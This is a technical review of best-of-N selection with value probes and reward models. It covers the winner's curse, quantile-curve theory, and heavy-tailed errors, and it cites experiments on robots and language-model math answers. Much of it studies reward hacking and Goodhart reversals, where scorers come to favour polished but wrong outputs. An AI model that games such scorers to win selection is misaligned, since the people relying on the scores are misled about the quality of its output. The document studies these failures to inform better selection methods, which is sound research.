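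To shrink scores correctly, an engineer has to know the spread of the true values and of the errors, which Ben-Haim raises as the main difficulty with the remedy. If the uncertainty estimates are wrong, unequal shrinkage can replace a good choice with a worse one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) takes a related approach, subtracting a separate uncertainty estimate from each candidate's score.

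Hu and Tang tested the equal-uncertainty version on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the researchers picked the one that did best on a small set of questions. They then measured its lead over the average version again on other questions. With 16 questions for selection, only 1 to 51 percent of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. The normal model predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings and several sizes of question set. It overestimated the fraction where extreme differences between versions were common.

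When selection used 16 questions, the winners' measured lead was on average 5.0 percentage points too high. Shrinking the lead, using a reliability estimated only from the selection data, brought the average to within 0.6 points of the lead on held-out questions. Individual reliability estimates were imprecise, so the correction worked better on average than in any single run.

These errors came from testing on a small sample of questions, so they were close to the random noise assumed in the model. A probe's errors also come from shortcuts, so its reliability must be estimated from the candidates' actual outcomes.

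### Errors that candidates share

In the normal model, the candidates' errors are independent. In practice, the candidates share a prompt or camera image and often much of their hidden state, so a probe may overrate or underrate all of them together.

An error that is the same for every option changes the forecast but not the choice, and if it averages zero over many situations, it adds nothing to the average overestimate. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. The average overestimate is zero if the errors always agree, and the full amount if they always disagree, because one estimate is then always too high.

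Most errors are partly shared among the candidates. In the equal-spread example, suppose half of the error variance is common to all of them. Only the other half affects selection, so the within-state correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.82. With 16 candidates, the true gain rises from 1.25 to 1.44 and the average shortfall falls from 1.25 to 0.72. An engineer who measures only a probe's total error will therefore underestimate the gain from selection.

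Selection gains less when similar candidates also have similar true values. If a policy produces only four distinct actions and samples each four times, the 16 candidates offer no more choice than four, and the expected gain is 0.73 instead of 1.25. The nominal N can therefore greatly overstate the number of distinct choices, in which case both the true gain and the shortfall are smaller than the formula predicts.

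### Errors that depend on true value

A good probe's errors can be correlated with true value. The shrunken scores, for example, are too low for the best candidates and too high for the worst, so their errors are negatively correlated with true value. The correlation is −0.71 when the raw scores' errors and the true values have equal spreads. Yet the shrunken scores don't overestimate the chosen candidate on average, and choosing by them gives the same candidate as choosing by the raw scores.

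A more general version of the model covers both cases. If score and true value are jointly normal, with any correlation between error and true value, then

true gain = b · score gain, where b = ρ · σ_V / σ_S

The number b is the slope of the line that best predicts true value from score among candidates in the same situation. If b is 1, choosing the highest-scoring candidate raises true value by as much as it raises the score. If b is between 0 and 1, true value rises by less than the score, so the winner disappoints, and if b is above 1, it rises by more. If b is negative, the probe tends to give worse candidates higher scores, and adding more candidates lowers the winner's true value.

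Fitting a probe by least squares pushes the slope toward 1, because least squares shrinks predictions when the inputs carry little information. With unlimited data of the right kind, the candidate the probe chooses would not disappoint. Two problems usually prevent this. A probe fitted to too few examples makes predictions that vary too much, which lowers the slope on new data. The slope may also be 1 across all the training data but much lower within a single state, which a calibration check on pooled data would miss. Measuring the within-state slope requires outcomes for several candidates from the same state.

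Li and colleagues worked out a similar condition for a scorer that only accepts or rejects actions. Selection beats a random choice exactly when

P(accept | good action) + P(reject | bad action) > 1

A scorer beats random choice only if it accepts good actions more often than bad ones. Overall accuracy above 50 percent isn't enough. Suppose 80 percent of actions are good, and the scorer accepts 70 percent of the good ones and 90 percent of the bad ones. It is right 58 percent of the time, but only about 76 percent of the actions it accepts are good, compared with 80 percent of actions chosen at random.

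The size of the errors can also depend on a candidate's true value. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that selection can end up worse than random if the largest errors occur among bad candidates, even when each error is normally distributed with mean zero.

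## When more candidates lower the true value

Under the normal model, a wider search makes the forecast less accurate but still improves the choice, unless higher scores go with lower true values across the whole range. A wider search can also make the choice worse when the probe ranks most candidates well but badly overrates a small group, even a very small one.

### One overrated candidate in a hundred

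Suppose 30 percent of the candidates in some situation would succeed. Another 69 percent would fail, and the probe scores them below all the successes. The remaining 1 percent would also fail, but they get the highest scores of all. Best-of-N then succeeds when the draw includes at least one success and none of the overrated candidates. All N candidates avoid the overrated group with probability 0.99^N, and all N are low-scoring failures with probability 0.69^N, so

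success rate = 0.99^N − 0.69^N

| N | Draw includes an overrated failure | Success with this probe | Success with a perfect probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 4% | 73% | 76% |
| 10 | 10% | 88% | 97% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% | 100% |
| 120 | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% | 100% |

The success rate peaks at ten candidates. Up to that point, sampling more helps because it reduces the main risk, which is that no candidate succeeds. Beyond ten, the main risk is drawing a failure that the probe overrates. The winning score keeps rising as candidates are added, but with more than about 120, selection succeeds less often than the policy would alone.

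Ordinary tests could easily miss the problem. Each success outscores 69 of every 70 failures, so the probe's AUROC, the share of success-failure pairs it orders correctly, is 0.986. A test set of 100 candidates has a 37 percent chance of containing no overrated ones.

The damage starts sooner when overrated candidates are more common. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, worked out a similar example with five possible outputs. When the highest score went to a poor output that the policy produces 0.5 percent of the time, the average true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.68 at N = 8, then fell towards 0.10 as N grew. When it went to a worthless output that the policy produces half the time, the average fell from 0.31 to 0.18 with just two candidates.

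### The quantile curve

A general condition for reversal depends on how true value varies across the full range of probe scores. Each candidate has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's candidates in that situation that the probe scores lower. The *quantile curve* Q(u) is the average true value of the candidates at rank u. In the example, Q is 0 up to u = 0.69, 1 from there to 0.99, and 0 above that.

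A candidate at rank u wins if the other N − 1 candidates all rank lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so the winner's rank has the density N·u^(N−1). Averaging Q over that density gives the expected true value of the chosen candidate:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

In the example, the integral covers the interval where Q is 1 and again gives 0.99^N − 0.69^N. The formula requires the policy to sample its candidates independently, but no assumption about the errors is needed.

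Only the ranks of the scores matter, so recalibrating the probe with a function that preserves their order can't remove a reversal, even if it makes the scores accurate on average. If every score were accurate, meaning that candidates with score s had an average true value of s, Q could never fall. In the example, making every score accurate would require moving the top 1 percent to the bottom, which changes the order.

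As N grows, the density N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1. The winner has an average rank of N/(N+1) and comes from the top 1/N of the policy's candidates about 63 percent of the time. With 64 candidates, half of the winners come from roughly the top 1 percent. Best-of-N therefore depends mostly on the top 1/N of the quantile curve, which AUROC weights very little.

Gui and colleagues turn this into a bound. If two probes have the same quantile curve except in the top fraction δ, their success rates under best-of-N differ by at most

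1 − (1 − δ)^N

A defect confined to the top 0.1 percent of candidates can change the success rate by at most 1 percentage point with ten candidates, but by up to 63 points with a thousand.

Engineers can estimate the curve by carrying out a pool of candidates from each situation, recording how each one does and sorting them by score. One pool of K candidates gives an estimate of V(N) for every N up to K, but no information about larger N. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any pool size, two quantile curves can look almost the same up to that size even though one later falls back to the average.

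### The condition for a reversal

Adding one more candidate changes the outcome only if the newcomer outscores the current winner. The effect is then the difference in Q between their two ranks. Averaged over all possible draws, it is

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u)

The factor u^N is the probability that the current winner ranks below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the newcomer ranks above it. Together they weight each rise or fall in Q by the chance that the newcomer jumps over it. In the example, Q rises by 1 at u = 0.69 and falls by 1 at u = 0.99, so the change is

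0.69^N · 0.31 − 0.99^N · 0.01

This is a gain of 20 percentage points from one candidate to two, and a loss of 0.1 points from ten to eleven. The first term shrinks much faster than the second as N grows, because the current winner soon ranks above 0.69 almost every time.

If the quantile curve Q never falls, every contribution to the integral is zero or positive, so more candidates never lower the true value. Gui and colleagues also prove that V(N) never has more turning points than Q, and that for large enough N it moves in the same direction as the top end of Q. A dip in the middle of Q may never make V(N) fall, but a fall at the very top always does once N is large enough. A fall that starts at rank u begins to matter most when N is around u/(1 − u), which is 99 for a fall at the 99th percentile. V(N) can peak much earlier, as in the example, if there is little left to gain by then.

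If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) does the same, so once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one will help. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used this property to find the best N from a sample of scored and labelled answers. They concluded that V(N) has at most one turning point, so it can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

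Their theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad, because the guarantee requires Q itself to turn at most once. If the very highest scores in the example, given to one candidate in 10,000, instead belong to successes, the success rate still peaks at 88 percent with ten candidates and falls to about 5 percent near N = 460, but then climbs to 63 percent at N = 10,000. Averaging over different situations could also produce several turns, for instance if easy tasks peak early and hard ones late.

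### How the type of error shapes the top of the curve

The quantile curve shows whether a reversal will happen but not why. To connect it with the probe's errors, return to the model in which the score is the true value plus an independent error. Let true value be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let f be the density of the error. A successful candidate with score s must have an error of s − 1, and a failed one must have an error of s. By Bayes' rule,

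odds of success at score s = overall odds of success × f(s − 1) / f(s)

The table gives the resulting chance of success when half of all candidates succeed. The first three rows follow from this formula. In the last row, failures have larger errors than successes.

| Error distribution | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 6 | s = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.99% | 100% |
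| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 71% | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for successes and 2 for failures | 67% | 14% | 0.07% | almost 0 | 0% |

When errors are normally distributed, the density falls by a larger factor with each unit increase in error. An error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so a candidate that scores 10 is almost certainly a success. Adding more candidates therefore keeps helping, but more and more slowly.

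If the probe's errors follow a Laplace distribution, each extra unit of error in either direction reduces the density by the same factor, here e ≈ 2.72. Above a score of 1, higher scores are therefore no stronger evidence of success, so the success rate of best-of-N levels off at 73 percent.

**Heavy-tailed errors.** The Student's t distribution has tails that follow a power law, so extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99. An extreme score then carries almost no information about success, and the winner's average true value returns to the policy's own average. If selection beats the policy at any N, it must therefore peak at some finite N and then get worse. In the example with half the candidates succeeding, Gui and colleagues calculated that the best N is 5 for a t distribution with one degree of freedom,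 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. (Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails.)

Gui and colleagues prove the same three outcomes for any bounded true values. With normal errors, the winner's average true value approaches the best possible value. With Laplace errors, it settles between the best possible value and the average, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average.

They also find that selection is safe at every N, whatever the candidates' true values, if the logarithm of the error's density never curves upward. If it curves upward anywhere, the quantile curve falls for some pair of true values. Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors can violate this condition. If a probe's errors are normally distributed 99.9 percent of the time and heavy-tailed otherwise, nearly all the selected candidates will have heavy-tailed errors once N is large enough. Making those errors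 rarer only raises the N at which the fall begins.

### Why heavy tails waste selection

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post by two of the researchers who later wrote up the results as a paper, gives an intuition for the difference. A very high score needs a high true value, a large error or some of both. If both are normally distributed, increasingly extreme values of either one rapidly become rarer. Of the draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are also at least five above it. A high total is therefore most likely to come from a moderately high true value combined with a moderately large error.

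When true value and error both have heavy tails, a high total is more likely to come almost entirely from one of them than from moderate amounts of both. If error has the heavier tail, it is the main source of high totals, and stronger selection increases the error without increasing the true value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers accepting every candidate that scores above a threshold t, rather than best-of-N, and then raising t. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted candidates returns to the average over all candidates. True values with an upper limit, such as success probabilities, always meet this tail condition. If errors instead have a tail lighter than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted candidates rises without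 limit.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that keeping a trained policy close to the original in KL divergence doesn't prevent this. Take the candidates that score above t, and raise their combined probability to c/t for some constant c. Each of them scores more than t, so together they add about c to the average score. The KL divergence is about

(c/t) · ln(probability ratio)

where the ratio compares the new probability of scoring above t with the old one. For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, and c can be as large as anyone likes. The resulting policy is almost identical to the original and has an enormous average score, with no meaningful gain in true value.

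Readers of the blog post objected that "catastrophic" is too strong a word for an outcome no worse than not selecting at all. The researchers replied that independent errors can't produce anything worse, and that a method that adds nothing to an unsafe policy leaves it unsafe. Readers also objected that independent errors are implausible. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world full of artificial smiling faces, and the errors of a measure that fails this way don't behave like random noise. This second objection matters more for probes, because shortcuts and unfamiliar hidden states produce errors that depend on the kind of candidate being scored.

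### Larger errors among bad candidates

The last row of the table shows how selection can do worse than random choice when the largest errors occur among bad candidates. Successes score 1 higher than failures on average, and a random success outscores a random failure about 67 percent of the time. A candidate that scores 2 is probably a success, but one that scores 6 is almost certainly a failure. To score 6, a success would need an error five times the usual spread for successes, while a failure would need an error only three times the usual spread for failures.

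The reason is visible in the logarithm of the normal density. For a candidate with true value v and error spread σ(v), it contains the term

−(s − v)² / (2σ(v)²)

The part that grows as s² depends only on σ(v), while the part that depends directly on true value grows only in proportion to s. As s increases, the candidates with the widest errors therefore eventually rank highest, whatever their true value. Gui and colleagues prove that the winner's average true value approaches the true value at which the errors are widest, even if that is below the policy's average.

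Smaller errors can therefore do harm if they are smaller only for good candidates. Kwa and colleagues consider true values with a standard normal distribution and errors with a standard deviation of 2. If every candidate has such errors, true value rises without limit as the threshold goes up. Now remove the errors for all candidates whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. The scores have become more accurate, yet true value no longer rises without limit. It settles at 1, because almost all the extreme scores now come from the mediocre candidates. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but normal errors still favour the upper end of that range.)

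A probe could plausibly have this pattern. If it learned mostly from ordinary successes and failures, its errors could be largest on strange candidates, which are often bad.

### The first measurements

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure a reversal systematically in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The smaller models then chose among answers from a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

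Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the policy's own. For best-of-N they used the formula

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The gold reward followed a simple law:

gain in gold reward = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, with a scorer whose gain peaks at N = 10, the true value would fall back to the policy's average at around N = 740. The researchers chose the law after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

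Larger scorers had smaller values of β, so their benefit declined more slowly. More labels also helped, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than the smaller one because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

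The law predicts unlimited losses, so it can't hold indefinitely if true value is a probability. It also comes from experiments on 2022 models that used an artificial standard of quality, the gold reward, which is a larger reward model's score. A fall in the gold reward shows that the small reward model and the larger one score the highest-scoring answers differently, and people might agree with either.

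Since independent normal noise couldn't have caused the fall, Gao and colleagues attributed it mostly to answers unlike the scorer's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling-7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. An automated search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest scores, on sequences so improbable that a policy would almost never produce them. Kwa and colleagues concluded that errors in Gao's experiments probably depended on true value, though they couldn't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

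Khalaf and colleagues repeated the design on a smaller scale, with scorers of 44 million parameters and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They trained the scorers on 10,000 to 80,000 labelled pairs and in some runs reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With some of these scorers, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. When a scorer conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all.

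### Simulated errors

The theory describes what happens as N goes to infinity, so it doesn't show whether reversals occur at values of N anyone would use. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N with up to 512 candidates. True values were spread evenly around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between score and true value ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. They drew 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination of error type and correlation.

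The true value clearly fell in 24 of the 54 combinations in the main set. These were all the combinations with t-distributed errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, at all six correlations. Normal errors never caused a fall, and Laplace errors produced plateaus. t-distributed errors with 30 degrees of freedom are heavy-tailed, so the true value must eventually fall, but it had not done so by N = 512. Mildly heavy tails may therefore never matter in practice.

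A better scorer delayed the fall in true value and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the loss after it from 0.50 to 0.30. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at N = 128 and the loss was 0.02.

Errors that were larger for bad candidates did much more damage. At a correlation of 0.5, true value peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 1.94 by N = 512. The best possible true value was 1.73, so the chosen candidates ended up worse than random ones. At a correlation of 0.8, true value still fell after N = 32, although the scorer's ranking accuracy was 0.83. At 0.9 and above, it did not fall within 512 candidates. When the errors were larger for good candidates, true value was highest at N = 512 in every case.

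### Real candidate pools

With real reward models, reversals were much rarer. Gui and colleagues had a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored the answers, both with and without the question. Of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and scoring method, only one had a statistically clear fall in the success rate. In that combination, Tulu 3, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored answers to the competition problems without the questions. The success rate peaked at 4 candidates and had dropped 6 percentage points by N = 256. The top-scoring 1 percent of answers were correct less often than the average answer, as the theory requires.

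The clear fall disappeared when the researchers replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the usual conversation format, so the missing question wasn't enough to cause it. Presenting an answer as if it were the user's message may have made the scorer less reliable.

The other experiment used a public collection with 32 answers per prompt, written by four language models. It covers mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Thirteen reward models on five tasks gave 65 combinations. In 59 of them, the top eighth of the scores held better answers than average. The six exceptions were all in programming:

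| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best N | Success lost by N = 32 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B had a statistically clear rise and fall. The last four models were poor judges of code. Their ranking accuracy was below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and they made results worse from the second candidate on. The evidence is weaker for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B, whose losses might be due to chance. Being large did not prevent losses, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters.

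The wrong programs that scored highest looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13 percent longer and more often included a description of the function, but less often contained examples or checks. Gui and colleagues caution that these are only correlations.

The risk also depended on which policy wrote the answers. The eighth of Llama-3-8B's programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, while the top eighth of Claude 3 Haiku's were correct 13 points less often. A scorer that passes a test on one policy can therefore fail on another.

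Overall ranking accuracy predicted when using fewer candidates would have helped almost as well as the top of the quantile curve did. Both identified nearly all of these cases, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98, and the difference could be chance. High overall accuracy can occur alongside poor results among the top-scored candidates, as in the 1 percent example, but that wasn't the usual problem in these pools. With only 32 candidates per prompt, the experiment could hardly have detected a defect limited to the top 0.1 percent.

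### What carries over to value probes

The quantile identity and the results that follow from it apply to a value probe exactly as they do to a reward model with billions of parameters, because they use only the order of the scores and the outcomes of the candidates. If a probe's quantile curve falls at the top, best-of-N will eventually get worse, and if the curve never falls, it won't. However, the identity describes only a single choice. When a probe chooses repeatedly during a long task, its earlier choices affect which situations come later, and the quantile curve may be different in those situations.

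Neither the measured frequency of reversals nor the shape of the error tails carries over from reward models to linear probes. Reward models learn from comparisons of finished texts, often across many subjects, whereas a linear probe reads hidden states directly and learns from the outcomes of one policy, sometimes from a few thousand examples. The probe's errors could therefore have lighter or heavier tails than those of the reward models that Kwa and Gui studied.

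A linear probe's score is bounded if the hidden states have bounded length, but that doesn't protect it from the problem heavy tails cause. In the 1 percent example, the scores could all lie between 0 and 1. Passing any heavy-tailed score through a logistic function would also confine it to that range without changing any of the choices.

For the same reason, a histogram of probe scores can't show whether a reversal is coming. Starling-7B's scores looked normal in Kwa's test on general text, yet it was among the most harmful scorers of code in Gui's pools. In those pools, the spread of the top scores did not usefully predict where a smaller N would help, with an AUROC of 0.36. For a yes-or-no outcome, a reversal depends on how common successes and failures are among the highest-scoring candidates, and measuring that requires carrying those candidates out. An engineer needs several hundred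 candidates in a given situation to get even a handful in the top 1 percent.

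## What happened when probes chose among candidates

In published experiments, probes have chosen among 2 to 64 candidates. They mostly beat a random choice, and no experiment clearly showed outcomes improving and then worsening as the number of candidates grew. The robot experiments are the hardest to interpret because the probe was rarely used alone and the samples were small.

### What the robot probe could predict

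Zhang and colleagues fitted their probes to 1,400 recorded successful and failed attempts at LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse. The table compares probes that read different inputs.

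| Input to the probe | R² on new attempts at familiar tasks | R² on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5, image encoder | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2, a general image network | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP, a general image-and-text network | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection, with no learned features | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| The robot's own position readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the attempt completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

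Probes of general image networks did almost as well as probes of the robot policy. Much of the probe's signal may therefore come from how the scene looks, such as how close an object is to its goal, rather than from a value estimate that the policy computes. That signal would still be useful for selection if it ranked the candidates correctly.

The probes transferred much less well on RobotWin, another simulated benchmark. Pi0.5 probes reached an R² of 0.83 to 0.87 on familiar tasks but −0.78 to −0.93 on unseen ones. The rank correlations with the target were also only 0.11 to 0.18, so the probes mostly lost the ordering too. A harmless shift in all the scores could make R² negative, but it would not change the ordering.

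To check that the probe wasn't just detecting the task or the elapsed time, the researchers compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step whose targets differed by at least 0.20. The main probe scored the better moment higher in 94 percent of 4,605 pairs, and ten versions of the probe averaged 92 percent.

This rules out two shortcuts, but it is an easier test than ranking candidates from the same state, because the two moments in a pair always come from different attempts, and in one of them the arm may already have gone visibly wrong. Candidates share a starting state and differ only in their next five actions.

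### Choosing the robot's actions

If any of the 16 action snippets completed the task in simulation, the selector chose the successful snippet with the highest probe score. Otherwise, it put the probe score and the simulator's reward on the same scale, added them, and chose the snippet with the highest total.

The researchers focused on three tasks that Pi0.5 completed less than 40 percent of the time, which left room for improvement. The table gives success rates in percent.

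| Task | Episodes per method | Pi0.5 alone | Random choice | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a plate | 300 | 26.7 | 33.7 | 44.3 |
| Put a bottle on a wine rack | 300 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 44.0 |
| Open a middle drawer | 150 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 39.3 |

Random choice is a fairer baseline than Pi0.5 alone because, like the selector, it made a new plan after every five actions, while Pi0.5 alone carried out each planned sequence directly. The selector beat random choice by 10.7 percentage points on the plate task (p = 0.003) and 8.0 on the wine rack task (p = 0.026). On the drawer task, the difference could easily be due to chance. In the original run of 150 episodes per task, the selector succeeded in 42.4 percent of episodes across the three tasks and random choice in 36.9 percent, a borderline result (p = 0.061).

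These gains can't be credited to the probe alone, because the experiment didn't test a selector that used only the simulator's success and reward signals. If the simulator gives no reward until a task is finished, the probe made most of the choices by itself. But the selector could still check 16 snippets at every decision for one that finished the task. That check, which a physical robot can't do, may account for a good part of the improvement.

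Zhang and colleagues tried to do without the simulator by training a second scorer to predict the selector's preferences. In 50 episodes per method, choosing with this scorer opened a top drawer 43 times, compared with 35 for random choice, but it opened a middle drawer only 23 times, compared with 25. On RobotWin, the scorer ordered 52 percent of pairs correctly, which is close to guessing.

### Too few episodes to see a reversal

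The same group also varied the number of candidates, using 50 episodes for each setting:

| | N = 8 | N = 16 (main runs) | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, random choice | 32% | 33.7% | 34% |
| Plate, selector | 42% | 44.3% | 48% |
| Wine rack, random choice | 30% | 36.0% | 46% |
| Wine rack, selector | 34% | 44.0% | 44% |

On the wine rack, the selector's lead over random choice went from 4 points to 8 and then to −2 as N grew. The selector did equally well with 16 and 32 candidates, so the final drop came from a rise in random choice's success rate. That rate rose from 30 to 46 percent overall, which chance can produce when each result is based on 50 episodes. The number of candidates can't explain the rise, because a random pick from 32 samples has the same distribution as a random pick from 8.

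Small samples can also mislead in the drawer task. The selector beat random choice by 16 points in an early run of 50 episodes, but by only 2 points in the main run of 150. Detecting a 5-point fall from a success rate of about 44 percent, at twice its standard error, would require roughly 800 episodes for each value of N. With 16 candidates, an episode takes about eight minutes, so 800 episodes would take more than four days on one machine.

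### Scoring actions without a simulator

In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to do without a simulator, so they trained small neural networks that read the candidate action and image features from a fixed Pi0.5 policy. The simplest version has 481,000 parameters, which makes it larger and more flexible than a linear probe. Another version also reads recent images and actions. Both learned only from whether the policy's own attempts succeeded, using 100 simulated attempts per task.

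The version with history raised average success on four simulated tasks to 82.3 percent, compared with 78.8 percent for the policy alone and 77.5 percent for choosing at random among the same number of candidates. Each average is over 600 episodes, and the gain over the policy alone is only about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes are independent. Scoring the candidates made each decision take about 5 percent longer.

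The results on a physical robot were stronger. The success rate rose from 64 to 94 percent for putting a soft toy on a plate, from 38 to 52 percent for taking a cube from a drawer, and from 32 to 56 percent for putting a toy strawberry in a closet. With 50 trials per task and method, the drawer result alone could be due to chance, but the combined improvement is very unlikely to be (p = 0.0001).

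Hsieh and colleagues used only two candidates throughout. With N = 2, the gain from a single choice has an exact formula. Let p be the policy's success rate in some state and A the scorer's AUROC among the candidates there. The two candidates have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), and the scorer then picks the success with probability A instead of one half, so

gain = p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

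Only the overall ranking accuracy A matters. A scorer that badly overrates the top 1 percent of candidates has almost the same A as one that doesn't, so a test with two candidates can't distinguish them. It can reveal only a scorer that is wrong more often than right. (The robot chose again after every eight actions, so its total gain could exceed the limit for one choice.)

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports another robot experiment, in which a separately trained scorer chose among noisy copies of an action from an imitation policy. A single noisy copy, used without selection, earned an average return of 755 when opening a drawer and 878 when sliding a plate. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, returns were well below that from 16 candidates on, at 530 and 375. On the plate task, selection was already worse than a single copy with 4 candidates. A test with only two candidates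 might have missed this drop. With a scorer trained on 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single noisy copy at every number of candidates tested.

This scorer read the simulation's state rather than a policy's hidden states, so its results aren't direct evidence about probes. But value probes also often learn from small datasets, and here quadrupling the data changed the scorer's effect from harmful to beneficial.

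### Scoring the answers of language models

Language models allow larger tests because researchers can check every answer against a known solution. Guo and colleagues tested their linear scorer on three policies with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of mathematics problems. For each policy and problem set, they trained a new scorer on eight answers to each of 6,000 questions and tested it on 500 other questions. The table shows the percent accuracy, averaged over the three policies.

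| Problems | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 45.7 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| GSM8K, school problems | 71.0 | 86.8 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| AQuA, multiple-choice algebra | 50.7 | 68.6 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

Most of the benefit came from the first four candidates. Going from 16 to 64 took four times as much sampling and added only about 1 percentage point. Within the nine combinations, accuracy rose in 15 of the 18 steps from one N to the next, stayed level in one, and fell in two. Each fall was 1 point, or five questions out of 500, which chance could easily explain. On two other datasets, covering code comprehension and common sense, accuracy rose at every step for all three policies.

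Some of the separate reward models did much worse on exactly the same answers. Among the mathematics problems, the largest declines were on AQuA with answers from Ministral-8B, where a random choice was correct 56.6 percent of the time:

| Scorer | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
| Starling-7B | 56.4 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
| UltraRM-13B | 58.4 | 51.4 | 48.0 |
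| Skywork-8B | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Eurus-7B after further training | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| Linear hidden-state scorer | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 |

Choosing with Eurus-7B lowered accuracy from the start, and by N = 64 accuracy was half that of a random choice. With UltraRM-13B, accuracy seemed to rise and then fall, but the initial gain of 1.8 points is too small to be certain.

Training on the right distribution, rather than reading hidden states instead of text, seems to explain much of the difference. As the fifth row shows, Eurus-7B's decline disappeared when Guo and colleagues trained it further on answers that these policies had written to these kinds of problems, even though it still read only the text. Even without this training, Eurus-7B raised accuracy on AQuA from 53.6 percent to between 56.8 and 60.6 when it chose among answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

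The linear scorer had an advantage in every test because it was trained and tested on answers by the same policy to questions from the same dataset. Its results show how well such a scorer can work under favourable conditions, but not that it would hold up better than a reward model if the task or policy changed.

### A plateau on factual questions

On factual questions, adding candidates stopped helping sooner. Xi and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per question and chose the one with the highest probe score. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the chosen answer was correct 77.8 percent of the time with both 16 and 32 candidates, although the share of questions with at least one correct candidate rose from 86.0 to 87.9 percent.

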